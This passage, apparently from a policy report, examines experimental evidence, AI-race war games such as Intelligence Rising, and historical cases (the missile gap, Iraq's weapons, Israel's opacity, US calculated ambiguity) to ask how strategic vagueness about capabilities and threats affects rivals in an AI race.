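In the formal models, vagueness restrains or alarms a rival mainly because the rival plans for the worst. Economists have tested in the laboratory how many people plan this way, and researchers have run war games in which players act out an AI race. Many of these exercises measure only how people feel about unknown odds. A few come closer to strategic ambiguity by letting one player deliberately hide something and making another respond.

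### How many people plan for the worst

Ambiguity aversion may be less common in games than with Ellsberg's urn. Ivanov (2011), in *Attitudes to ambiguity in one-shot normal-form games*, classed 22 per cent of the players in his main treatment as ambiguity-averse, 46 per cent as neutral and 32 per cent as ambiguity-loving (leaning towards options with unknown odds). He also asked players what they expected their opponents to do, which helps distinguish ambiguity aversion from confidence that the opponent will spoil a risky move.

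Suppose governments in the hold-or-race example had the same mix of attitudes as the players in Ivanov's sample. The vague hint of sabotage, with a probability anywhere between 0 and 0.3, restrained only a rival that planned for the worst, so it would stop about 22 governments in 100. A believable announcement that the probability was 0.3 would stop all of them. Secrecy about the other side's programme would also push only those 22 into racing. When few governments are pessimistic, vague threats are therefore less useful and hidden capabilities less dangerous. The policies that suffer most are those that need two pessimistic audiences, as American policy towards Taiwan does, because two players picked at random from Ivanov's sample would both be ambiguity-averse less than 5 per cent of the time.

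People who avoid unknown odds may stop doing so when it means accepting a slightly smaller prize. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Decision-making*, Kelsey and le Roux (2016) offered 181 students in Exeter and Delhi bets on Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 balls marked X and 60 marked Y or Z in unknown proportion. When every bet had a prize of 100 points, 73 per cent chose X, which is the usual result. When the prize for X fell to 95, only 26 per cent chose it, and at 85, 19 per cent did. Someone who followed the maxmin rule and thought the urn might contain no Y balls or no Z balls would have chosen X every time. When the prize for X rose to 105, 27 per cent of the students still bet on unknown odds for a smaller prize.

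Officials may respond to ambiguity differently from students. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Berger and Bosetti in which participants in the 2015 Paris climate conference were ambiguity-averse on average. But they made individual choices under unknown odds, with no opponent, so the result doesn't show how they would treat a secretive government.

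Governments also decide in groups, and the evidence on groups is mixed. Kelsey and le Roux describe one experiment in which pairs of people would pay less for ambiguous gambles than their members would pay, on average, when deciding alone, and another in which discussion made people more neutral towards ambiguity. They also report that Ivanov attributed the small number of pessimists to altruism, because many players seemed to want the largest total payoff for both sides. Hostile governments are unlikely to share that motive, so his figure of 22 per cent may understate the share of pessimists among them.

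### Opponents whose moves are hard to predict

Kelsey and le Roux alternated the urn task with four games, two with strategic complements and two with strategic substitutes. Each player chose among three options. The theory predicts that players who doubt their own forecast of the opponent will make a cautious choice. The table shows the share of students who made that choice in the cases where Nash equilibrium clearly predicts a different one. One group played against students from their own university, and a group in Exeter played against students in India.

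| Game and player | Cautious choice against a local student | Cautious choice against a student in India |
|---|---|---|
| First game of complements, first player | 63% | 83% |
| Second game of complements, first player | 73% | 87% |
| Game of substitutes, first player | 67% | 67% |
| Game of substitutes, second player | 77% | 65% |

Most students chose cautiously in both kinds of game, as the theory predicts for pessimists. In the games of complements, no more than 17 per cent of first players made the Nash choice. The second game of substitutes had several Nash equilibria. In that game, 40 per cent of the first players facing local students chose the option that could give both sides an equal payoff, so fairness, as well as pessimism, evidently influenced their choices.

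Kelsey and le Roux had expected more caution towards foreigners, but they found no significant difference across all the games. Only about 30 students filled each role, so the rise from 63 to 83 per cent is about six people. A third group in Exeter played against both kinds of opponent, and its first players were less cautious towards the Indian students than towards local ones in the games of complements. The students knew that their choices could not affect what the Indian students earned, which may have changed how they played.

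The students' attitudes to the urn poorly predicted how they played against people. Those who played cautiously in the games were, if anything, slightly more willing to bet on the unknown balls. Of the 49 who gave up money to bet on those balls, 12 made the cautious choice in every game. So a leader who enjoys gambling on unknown odds may still fear the worst from a rival, and a study of officials' taste for gambles would not be enough to predict how they would respond to secrecy about AI.

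Changing the opponent can have a stronger effect. In *Granny versus Game Theorist*, Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2006) had people play against one another, a professor of game theory, or a grandmother who knew nothing about economic strategy. People were cautious more often against the grandmother than against the professor, whether the game had strategic complements or substitutes. Eichberger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that players found her harder to predict, assuming the players were ambiguity-averse. Some players may instead have had a definite view of how a novice would play.

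Both experiments varied who the opponent was, whereas a government that stops publishing details of its AI programme changes how much its rival knows about the same opponent. If the granny result carries over, a rival may be more cautious towards an inexperienced leader or an unfamiliar AI company even when neither is hiding anything.

In bargaining experiments by Greiner, which Kelsey and le Roux also describe, one person proposed how to divide some money, and in some versions the other could reject the offer. Participants did not reject equal splits, yet the possibility of rejection affected what proposers did. As in the model of the newcomer and the price war, a threat can evidently have some effect even when nobody plans to carry it out, at least when the target can play safe without giving up much.

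### A shared danger with unknown odds

Brañas-Garza and colleagues tested the maxmin rule on a representative sample of 1,500 people in Spain. Each person joined a group of five and had 5 euros in a shared safe. A thief might steal everything, but members could pay privately towards better security. If their payments reached a threshold, the money was safe 9 times out of 10, and if they fell short, it was stolen 9 times out of 10. The threshold was either 5 or 10 euros, with equal probability.

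The odds were known in that version. Other groups were told only that the threshold was 5 or 10 euros, or only that enough spending would protect the money at least 8 times out of 10. Some groups faced both kinds of vagueness. Suppose the other four members have paid 2 euros each. With known odds, a fifth member can expect to keep 2.70 euros by also paying 2, or 2.50 by paying nothing. With both kinds of vagueness, the fifth member can expect to keep 2.40 euros in the worst case by paying, and nothing by not paying. A pessimist therefore has a much stronger reason to pay when the odds are vague.

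Contrary to this prediction, people paid almost the same on average with both kinds of vagueness (2.77 euros) as with known odds (2.75 euros). The sample was large enough to make an increase of more than about 8 per cent unlikely. Vagueness also did not change what people expected other members to pay. With both kinds of vagueness, the more ambiguity-averse people tended to pay less, whereas under the maxmin rule they would pay more.

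This result is limited evidence about AI rivals. Groups already paid more than 13 euros on average, which was above the higher threshold, so they had little need to pay more. The instructions did not stress that some of the odds were unknown, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues suspect that many people form much the same impression from a precise probability as from a range. Inattention seems unlikely to explain the result, because people who did well on a test of careful thinking did not react to the vagueness either. Still, an intelligence agency would examine the gap between a firm estimate and a range much more closely than a survey respondent would. The danger also came from a thief with no strategy, so nobody was vague on purpose and paying for security could not provoke anyone.

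### When the chance of punishment is vague

Experiments on law enforcement are closer to deterrence, because participants must decide whether to break a rule while unsure of the penalty. In a laboratory game about speeding, 125 students in California could obey the limit and receive 60 cents, or speed and receive a dollar, less any fine. One set of rules gave speeders a one-in-three chance of a 90-cent fine, and another gave them a two-in-three chance of a 45-cent fine, so the average fine for speeding was 30 cents under both.

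In the opening rounds, the computer picked one of the two sets of rules at random, with equal probability, and did not tell the students which before they decided. They sped about 60 per cent of the time, significantly less than when they knew which rules applied. Vagueness cut violations without increasing the average fine. But the students knew that each set of rules was equally likely and could have worked out the overall odds, so they faced a complicated form of risk, in the sense used here. The vague rounds also came first, when the students had the least experience of the game.

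Economists at Purdue University let one player decide whether to be vague. In their experiment, 182 students played officers and drivers. An officer paid for patrols on two roads and could either show the driver how the patrols were divided or reveal only the total. The driver could then speed on either road or obey the limit. The experiment measures how people respond to an opponent's deliberate vagueness, but it covers only vagueness about how known resources are divided.

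Hiding how patrols were divided between roads reduced speeding when patrols were light and increased it when they were heavy, compared with showing drivers an equal level of patrols on the road they would choose. Criminologists have found similarly that, for some crimes, a vague chance of punishment deters more than a better-known chance when the chance is low, and less when it is high. If governments respond similarly, vagueness suits a state that would probably not retaliate against a rival's AI programme, while one that almost certainly would retaliate should make that clear.

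In the Purdue game, officers who aimed to prevent speeding had to pay for more patrols when they hid the division. They earned more when they revealed it, and did so about 74 per cent of the time when they had a choice. This fits the proof by Rabanus and colleagues about leaders with a single follower, although in the game the computer showed drivers the officer's true choice, which made any announcement credible.

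An experiment on tax compliance found at best weak evidence of ambiguity aversion. People responded to changes in the probability of punishment when they knew the probability, but hardly at all when it was vague. A government that relies on vague threats may therefore gain little by becoming more willing to carry them out, because its rivals may not notice the difference.

All these experiments left the penalty unclear but made the violation obvious. A red line may be vague about what counts as a violation. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, studied unclear rules in experiments with 3,226 American online workers. They describe ambiguity about whether a rule applies as "wiggle room" that people use to bend rules in their own favour. A government that wants to race could do the same by arguing that its latest training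 run was not quite the kind a rival had warned against. A pessimistic government might keep well away from the line, but the experiments give a threatening state little reason to count on that.

### Secrecy and attack in Intelligence Rising

War games offer players richer choices than laboratory games do, but they allow weaker comparisons. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about an AI race, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, representing the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and research projects, and they can keep either secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes with dice. At least 39 of the sessions included people who worked on AI development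 or governance or were training to do so.

In most games, players condemned others' misconduct in public while using underhand methods in private. One example is a company that signs a treaty that bans advancing AI until safety research is complete, then continues the work in secret. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and it often surprised players late in the game, when they had little time to recover.

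In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from obtaining what the game calls radically transformative AI, its most advanced level of technology. In the facilitators' example, China and the Chinese company Tencent learn, from public research or by spying, that Google's parent company Alphabet is pursuing this technology. They then launch a cyberattack to halt the work or steal the results. Learning of the leader's capability prompts the attack, and the rivals would have learned of it sooner if the leader had been more open.

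The side that was behind did not know how the winner would treat it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the losing side will feel justified in attacking if no agreement protects its independence after the race, because a rival's success could then look like a threat to its existence. They came to regard guarantees of autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical. The remedy for the attacks would then be assurance about intentions. Because a winner could break its word once it had the technology, they think a guarantee would need very strong technical and institutional safeguards.

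The games also offer some evidence about hidden capability. The facilitators observed that building up conventional military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this may be because conventional forces grow in public, while teams could often increase their cyber power in secret. But players also saw cyberattacks as breaking fewer norms than military force, and they could use cyber power to steal research, so secrecy may not have been the cause.

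When companies in the war games made all their research public, they almost always began racing to advance as fast as possible. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost all games. Companies could see from the public research how far their competitors had advanced, but it gave them no reason to think those competitors would stop.

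These observations come from three facilitators who helped to design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they mostly report that something happened "often" or "in quite a few games" without giving counts. Most players came from Europe or North America, so their portrayal of Chinese leaders may be inaccurate. The rules also encouraged some of the behaviour by allowing secret actions and giving teams conflicting goals. A team that attacks in the closing minutes faces fewer consequences than a real government would.

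Every game allowed secrecy, so the facilitators had no open games to compare with the secretive ones. In the laboratory, experimenters usually supplied the range of possibilities themselves or relied on strangers being hard to predict. The games and experiments therefore did not test whether deliberate vagueness about AI makes a rival government take a wider range of possibilities seriously and then act on the worst of them, as the wider argument requires. A direct test would give several groups of officials the same AI crisis, vary separately what they knew about the other side's capabilities, intentions and threats, and record their estimates as well as their decisions.

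A few teams in Intelligence Rising agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together. Some facilitators then asked each party privately whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating harder if the players had put more work into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources chose to cheat, and discovery of the cheating could end the agreement and lead to cyber or military conflict. The facilitators thought agreements had the best prospects when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on rigorous checks, but teams rarely prioritised audits of AI laboratories.

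## Historical cases of hidden capability: the missile gap and Iraq's weapons

Archives can show what each side in a confrontation knew and feared, if a government opens its files or an invader seizes them. Two cases of hidden capability have left unusually full records. From 1957 to 1961 the Soviet Union let Americans believe that it was far ahead in long-range missiles, and from 1991 to 2003 Iraq left other governments unsure whether it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Both states had much less than their rivals feared and were hiding that weakness.

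### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Several weeks later the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) traces the American public's belief in a growing "missile gap" to these two events. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged it. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and in November 1959 he claimed that a single plant had made 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year.

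The rocket was too cumbersome to be a practical weapon. According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, the Soviet Union had deployed four by mid-1960, at Plesetsk, north of Moscow, and never deployed others. Khrushchev admitted years later that the rocket had been "only a symbolic counterthreat".

American intelligence agencies could not see this. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), an internal study by Howard Stoertz, records how the agencies' estimates changed.

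| Date of estimate | Estimated Soviet force | Period it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 ICBMs | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | September 1961 |

The 1957 figure described what the Soviet Union could do if it tried, while the 1960 figure described what analysts thought it would probably do. Switching from the worst case to a best estimate brought analysts closer to the truth, but even the low end of the 1960 range was 35 times the real number.

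Stoertz blames the overestimate on thin evidence. The agencies could monitor Soviet test flights, so they knew that the missile worked, but they could not watch the vast areas where launchers might stand. They therefore did not conclude from the lack of evidence that there were no launchers. Instead, they based their estimates on what Soviet industry could produce and how much they thought Moscow would value the weapon, and they assumed a smooth build-up. They later concluded that the Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of these missiles and wait for a better model.

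Analysts also felt that they had to give an estimate. In a briefing he drafted in February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, admitted that the evidence on Soviet missile deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that his office could have waited for better evidence before giving any numbers if the weapon had been less important. Because the danger was so grave, analysts produced figures that their evidence could not support. Anyone who has to estimate a secretive rival's progress in AI is likely to face the same pressure.

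### What the satellites changed

Reconnaissance satellites ended the uncertainty in stages. The first successful mission of the American Corona satellite, in August 1960, narrowed the range of possible Soviet deployments, according to Dwayne Day's *Of myths and missiles*. In January 1961 Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, who firmly believed in the missile gap, studied the photographs themselves. Military Wiki notes that Soviet launchers were large enough to spot easily, but that none appeared in any picture.

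Official opinion took longer to change. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, supplied documents about his country's missile problems, but they contradicted what analysts expected, and nobody was yet sure he was reliable. The official estimate of June 1961, at the height of a crisis over Berlin, therefore stayed cautious, according to Weapons and Warfare. The estimate fell in September. According to Day, definitive proof that the unexplored parts of Siberia were not filled with missiles came from a satellite mission late that year. Khrushchev's secrecy may thus have made the United States more cautious over Berlin, though only for a few months.

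Disclosure can restrain a pessimistic rival only if it rules out the rival's highest estimates, as satellite photographs did for Soviet missile numbers. The launchers were large and stood in the open, and the satellites eventually covered enough ground that the absence of launchers in the photographs was evidence that they did not exist. The United States could also take the photographs without Soviet consent. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but the images do not show what the AI models inside can do.

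### McNamara's worst plausible case

The United States kept building missiles after its analysts discovered their mistake. By September 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers underground, 656 more on 41 Polaris submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers. McNamara gave these totals in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), in which he also described his planning.

His aim was "assured destruction", the ability to destroy an attacker's society even after absorbing a surprise attack. He said planners working out how many weapons this required had to be conservative about both an enemy's capabilities and its intentions, and that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". This is close to the maxmin rule, with the word "plausible" limiting the set of priors.

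McNamara applied the rule strictly. When asked whether the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike, he said he believed it was not, but called the question "in a sense – irrelevant" because the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate whatever Moscow intended. Four hundred of the 2,200 weapons on alert would have destroyed over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The other 1,800 were a large surplus for most purposes, but a planner who feared losing four in every five weapons to a surprise attack could have counted on only 440, 40 more than that retaliation required.

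Elsewhere in the speech, McNamara recalled his position in 1961. The Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but had the factories to build many more. He had no evidence that it planned to use them fully, but he could not be certain that it would not, so he ordered a major build-up as insurance. He said that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. By this account, the United States knew from satellites how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not what it intended, so McNamara planned for the worst case.

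### Fear or politics

McNamara had reasons to tell the story this way, since by 1967 he was defending an arsenal much larger than he thought necessary, and it was more flattering to attribute its size to prudence than to politics. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), calls the speech "deeply conflicted" because McNamara condemned the arms race while endorsing a limited missile defence. Besides fear, McNamara also blamed a "mad momentum" that creates pressure to buy far more of any working weapon than prudence requires.

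The American build-up did not slow when estimates of Soviet missiles collapsed in 1961, which is evidence against the explanation that Americans were arming against missiles they thought the Soviet Union already had. McNamara told reporters that February that he saw no danger from a missile gap, yet Time's *Defense* lists a faster Polaris programme among the first changes he made on taking office. The supposed gap had figured in a very close presidential election, which made restraint politically awkward for the winner, John F. Kennedy.

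The armed services had their own interests. In the *National Intelligence Estimate* that the U.S. State Department has published, the head of Air Force intelligence expected a Soviet force near the top of the 140-to-200 range, while Stoertz records that the Army often dissented on the low side. The Air Force would operate America's own land-based missiles, so a high estimate of the Soviet force helped its case for a larger budget. According to Krepon, McNamara never managed to limit the number of weapons the services said they needed.

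Fear still shaped McNamara's private advice. In December 1962, more than a year after the correction, he advised Kennedy to "buy twice what any reasonable person would say is required", because the country could not under any circumstances risk having too few missiles. He gave a worst-case reason, but nobody calculates a worst plausible case by doubling the requirement. The doubling looks more like a margin added by a cautious official who distrusted all his numbers, or a figure large enough to satisfy generals who wanted more.

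Neither politics nor uncertainty explains the build-up alone. Politics explains the early acceleration better than fear of existing Soviet missiles does, but uncertainty about Soviet plans gave the build-up a justification that outlasted the gap. The two also reinforce each other, because when the standard is the worst plausible case, a military service can justify more missiles just by describing a danger that nobody can rule out. Soviet secrecy made many dangers hard to rule out.

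McNamara believed that each side's build-up triggered the other's, and that "even realistically potential actions" could trigger one. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had about as many ICBMs as the United States. But Krepon also quotes Harold Brown, a later secretary of defense, who said that the Soviets built up whether or not the Americans did. If Brown was right, greater American restraint in 1961 would have saved money but would not have ended the arms race.

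### Iraq's missing weapons

At first, Iraq was hiding real weapons programs. It had used chemical weapons extensively in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and by January 1991 was within a few years of a nuclear weapon. These details come from *Regime Strategic Intent*, a volume of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, which is usually called the Duelfer report after the group's head, Charles Duelfer. The American-led group searched for the weapons after the 2003 invasion.

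After an international coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up these weapons under supervision and made relief from economic sanctions depend on its compliance. Iraq declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons but tried to hide its biological and nuclear programmes. In July 1991, after inspections proved more thorough than expected, Saddam Hussein ordered his son-in-law Husayn Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq kept no proper record of the destruction, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone. One of Saddam's advisers considered the decision to destroy them secretly about as harmful to Iraq as the invasion of Kuwait.

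Husayn Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995. Fearing what he might reveal, Iraq's government admitted that its biological programme had been much larger than it had said, and UN inspectors destroyed the remaining facilities the next year. The Duelfer report concludes that Iraq had no militarily significant stocks by the mid-1990s, and the search after the invasion found no evidence that it had any in 2003. But other governments had seen Iraq lie for four years and admit it only under pressure.

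### Deterrence by doubt

The best-known explanation of why Saddam did not prove that he had disarmed is that he practiced "deterrence by doubt", letting his enemies, chiefly Iran, suspect he had weapons so that they would treat him as if he did. According to the Duelfer report, he thought that inconclusive UN findings made Iran hesitate, and that a thorough inspection would expose Iraq's weakness. Baliga and Sjöström built their model of refused inspections around this problem.

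The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), which Kevin Woods led for the American military's Joint Center for Operational Analysis, draws on captured documents and interviews with Iraqi leaders. It indicates that Saddam's ambiguity was also directed at Israel. Ali Hassan al-Majid, an adviser better known as Chemical Ali, recalled a meeting at which Saddam said that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but rejected a suggestion that it remove all doubt. He explained that doing so might encourage Israel to attack.

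Saddam also had to consider audiences inside Iraq. His forces had dropped bombs filled with nerve agent on Shia rebels in March 1991, and he believed chemical weapons had helped save his rule. Until late 2002 he hinted to his generals that he had "something in his hand", and when he finally told them he had nothing, morale dropped rapidly.

Iraq needed Washington to believe the opposite, since sanctions would end only if the United States and its allies accepted that the weapons were gone. Unlike the two small countries in Greenberg's game, Tehran and Washington feared the same thing, an armed Iraq. That fear gave Iran a reason to keep away but gave the United States a reason to invade and disarm Iraq, so doubt about the weapons could not restrain both.

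Saddam may not have seen the danger. He believed that the CIA was much better at spying than it was, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. If he assumed that the Americans knew the truth, he would have seen little harm in leaving Iran uncertain. He also did not plan around the worst case, as a maxmin planner would. The Duelfer report finds that his government regarded a full American invasion as the most dangerous threat it faced, but that Saddam considered one very unlikely and gave priority to preventing coups and revolts.

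The vagueness confused Iraqis as well. In the autumn of 2002 Saddam asked his ministers, "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" But the minister in charge of military industry began to wonder whether Iraq did have weapons, because President George W. Bush seemed so sure. Woods and colleagues found at least one other senior official who took Western governments' confidence as evidence that it did. These officials were relying on a belief that was itself based partly on Iraq's behaviour.

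There is less evidence for deterrence by doubt than its fame suggests. Al-Majid told interrogators that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, and most of the testimony comes from prisoners who feared prosecution. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) dismissed the Duelfer report's related claim, that Saddam meant to rearm after sanctions ended, as hearsay and conjecture. It is also unclear whether the doubt restrained Iran. Iraqi leaders already thought an Iranian attack unlikely, because Iran's forces were unready and other countries would probably step in. Doubt about Iraq's arsenal also did not stop Iran from firing more than 60 missiles at the camps of an Iranian opposition group inside Iraq in April 2001.

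### Why inspections did not settle the matter

Inspectors could not confirm that weapons were gone when nobody had recorded their destruction. Iraq also had little to gain by admitting past deceptions. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) argues that Iraq's leaders were trapped, because new revelations made an end to sanctions less likely, while continued denial kept sanctions in place. The leaders also had trouble controlling subordinates, which made it harder to adopt a consistent policy. Saddam saw no assurance that compliance would be rewarded, and he used to ask his ministers whether they would prefer sanctions with inspectors or without them.

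Some of the obstruction had nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction. Saddam was convinced that inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers, and in 1998 he barred them from a party headquarters for that reason, according to an Iraqi official whom the Duelfer report cites. Before inspections, his security service hid papers about his family, prisoners and human rights abuses, and the military industry ministry hid illegal purchases of conventional arms. On this view, the doubt about Iraq's weapons came partly from Saddam's fear for his life, which the inspectors he turned away had no way of knowing.

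By late 2002 Saddam wanted to cooperate. Inspectors returned that November and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before leaving in March 2003. Iraqi officers tried to clear out any remains of the old programmes, which looked like concealment. American intelligence intercepted one commander telling another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented the conversation to the UN in February 2003 as proof that Iraq was hiding them. Woods and colleagues conclude that the order was probably part of an attempt to comply.

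The study lists some events that remain puzzling, including an Iraqi intelligence officer's report in December 2002 that foreign scientists at one site had hidden from the inspectors. But analysts had learned from four years of real deception to interpret clean-up as concealment, and they kept doing so after the facts had changed. A declassified CIA review, quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), concluded that analysts had spent too little time on the idea that by the end of 1995 Iraq was mostly telling the truth.

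Corona's photographs of empty ground persuaded Washington because Soviet launchers were too large to hide from a camera. In Iraq, vials of a biological agent or a set of designs could be anywhere, so finding nothing at one site did not rule out weapons elsewhere. Inspectors could lower the probability that Iraq had weapons, but they could not rule out the worst case.

### How far fear drove the invasion

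Scholars still dispute why the United States invaded Iraq. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into two schools. The security school holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraq's weapons and links to terrorist groups. The hegemony school holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, including by spreading liberal democracy. If the hegemony school is right, the doubt about Iraq's weapons was mainly a public justification, and resolving it might not have prevented the war.

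Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro defend a version of the security view on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. They argue that the main motive for the war was to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which Washington thought would cause a large and rapid shift in the balance of power. Their argument resembles the case for racing in the hold-or-race example, with Iraq's expected gain in power as the downside of waiting.

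The history before 2003 suggests that doubt alone did not cause the war. Iraq had left other governments unsure about its weapons for most of a decade, and the United States had responded with sanctions, no-fly zones and several days of bombing in 1998. France and Russia faced the same uncertainty in 2002 and urged Iraq to accept inspectors. Washington's view changed after al-Qaeda's attack on 11 September 2001, which made the worst case look far worse because Americans could now picture an Iraqi weapon in the hands of terrorists. Saddam made this easier to picture by refusing to offer official condolences, although his ministers warned that silence would link Iraq with the attackers.

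A state that relies on keeping a rival in doubt therefore depends on events it cannot control. Even if it judges correctly how much uncertainty the rival will tolerate, an unrelated event can later make being wrong seem more dangerous to the rival.

In 2003 the American administration also presented a mistaken belief as fact when Powell told the UN that the United States knew Iraq had the agents. Sherman Kent, by contrast, had admitted in 1961 how little he knew. To the extent that administration officials believed what they said, they did not regard the odds as unknown, so the invasion is poor evidence of ambiguity aversion. It is better evidence that years of concealment can make a rival confident in a false belief.

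### Israel's undeclared arsenal

Israel has never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons, although almost everyone assumes it has them. This policy of "opacity" has lasted for decades. Israel has suffered attacks in that time, including Iraqi missile strikes in 1991, but no state has invaded it to remove its nuclear arsenal.

Unlike Iraq, Israel left its rivals in little doubt that it had nuclear weapons, despite its silence about them. In April 1990 Saddam told the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat that "Israel owns the atomic bomb", and added that this was not a big deal. He could not be sure how many bombs Israel had or what would lead it to use one. Israel's arsenal also made it extremely dangerous to try to disarm the country by force, whereas Iraq had nothing with which to punish an invader.

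Israel's relations with the United States mattered at least as much. The United States was the only country with the power to disarm Israel, and as a friend it had no reason to dwell on the worst that Israel might do. Unlike Iraq, Israel had also not promised to disarm after losing a war, so leaving questions about its weapons unanswered did not breach a ceasefire. Israel had all these advantages at once, so a single comparison cannot show which of them was decisive.

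Israel's undeclared arsenal still encouraged a rival to arm, even if it did not bring on an invasion. According to the Duelfer report, Saddam wanted weapons of mass destruction partly to restore a "strategic balance" with Israel, though Iran worried him more. An open declaration might have given rivals more reason to arm, because Arab governments would have found it harder to appear to do nothing.

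### The cases that leave no record

Failures are easier to study than successes. Historians know what Saddam said in private because his government fell and the victors captured its tapes, files and ministers. The CIA prepared its study of the missile gap years after the estimates had become notorious, for its director to use with an incoming administration. If a government considers an attack but drops the idea because it worries about what the target might be hiding, there may be no investigation and few records. The target may never learn how close it came to being attacked, and if its weapons were imaginary, it has a strong reason to keep its files closed.

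The resulting bias can be large. Suppose hiding a capability ends badly in 1 case out of 10, and historians learn of 90 per cent of the failures but only 10 per cent of the successes. Half the known cases will then be failures, five times the true rate. Historians can therefore use the missile gap and Iraq to study how secrecy alarms a rival, but not to estimate how often it does.

Governments can also credit their weapons with successes that had other causes. Saddam believed his chemical and biological weapons had deterred the coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. Woods and colleagues report that he also believed the Americans had stopped because they feared casualties. If fear of casualties was the real reason, he may have spent the next twelve years protecting the reputation of weapons that had never deterred an invasion.

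## Historical cases of vague threats: nuclear declaratory policy and Taiwan

Saddam believed his chemical and biological weapons had kept the coalition out of Baghdad in 1991, while American officials believed a vague threat had kept him from using them. Secretary of State James Baker called the approach "calculated ambiguity", and it became standing American policy on responding to chemical or biological attacks. American policy on Taiwan is similarly ambiguous. In both cases, the uncertainty is about how the United States would use its nuclear weapons and powerful navy, not whether it has them.

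### Reasons to leave a response unclear

A rival that faces a precise red line knows how far it can safely go. If a government promised nuclear retaliation for any attack that killed 10,000 people, a rival might plan one that would kill 5,000. In *Believe It or Not*, Costlow (2021) therefore favours a threat clear enough to deter but not so explicit that it invites aggression just short of the line. He defends a formula that the Obama and first Trump administrations both used, under which the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", to defend the vital interests of the United States or its allies and partners. Rivals have to judge which circumstances are extreme.

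A leader who has not promised a particular response can also choose one that fits the event without breaking a promise. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* summarises a student debate at Harvard in which participants argued that the American failure to enforce a 2012 red line on Syrian chemical weapons could invite others to test American threats.

These arguments concern the threatener's convenience and do not show that doubt deters better than certainty. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, rejects the common claim that deterrence requires uncertainty. In his account, a threat works if the harm from the punishment, multiplied by the probability the attacker assigns to it, exceeds what the attacker hopes to gain. If the attacker would gain 20 from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation, any probability above 0.2 is enough, and certainty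 would deter more strongly. Doubt helps only if it makes the attacker act on a higher probability than the true one, as a maxmin rival does when it plans around the highest probability in its range.

Thomas Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is easy to confuse with a vague threat. A government that makes a vague threat keeps control of its response and hides what it would decide. A government that makes Schelling's kind of threat gives up some control by putting ships or troops where an accident or a misread signal could start a war that neither side wants. The danger lasts until someone backs down.

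Suppose winning a dispute is worth 100 to each side and nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 for each. Neither could credibly threaten to start that war on purpose, but either might accept a 5 per cent risk of it, an expected loss of 50. The rival doesn't have to guess whether the threatener would choose to fight, because the war could start without anyone choosing it. But this kind of threat puts both sides in danger as soon as the ships sail, whereas a vague threat carries little risk until someone tests it.

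### The warning to Iraq

On 9 January 1991, six days before the UN's deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, Baker handed Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam. Aziz refused to deliver it. The White House released the text three days later in Fitzwater (1991), *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter*.

Bush wrote that he wanted to remove any "uncertainty or ambiguity" about the American position. He stated plainly that Iraq had to withdraw completely from Kuwait and that its military would escape destruction if it did. He also named three acts that the United States would not accept: using chemical or biological weapons, destroying Kuwait's oil installations, and terrorism against the coalition. But he was vague about the punishment for these acts, warning only of "a terrible price".

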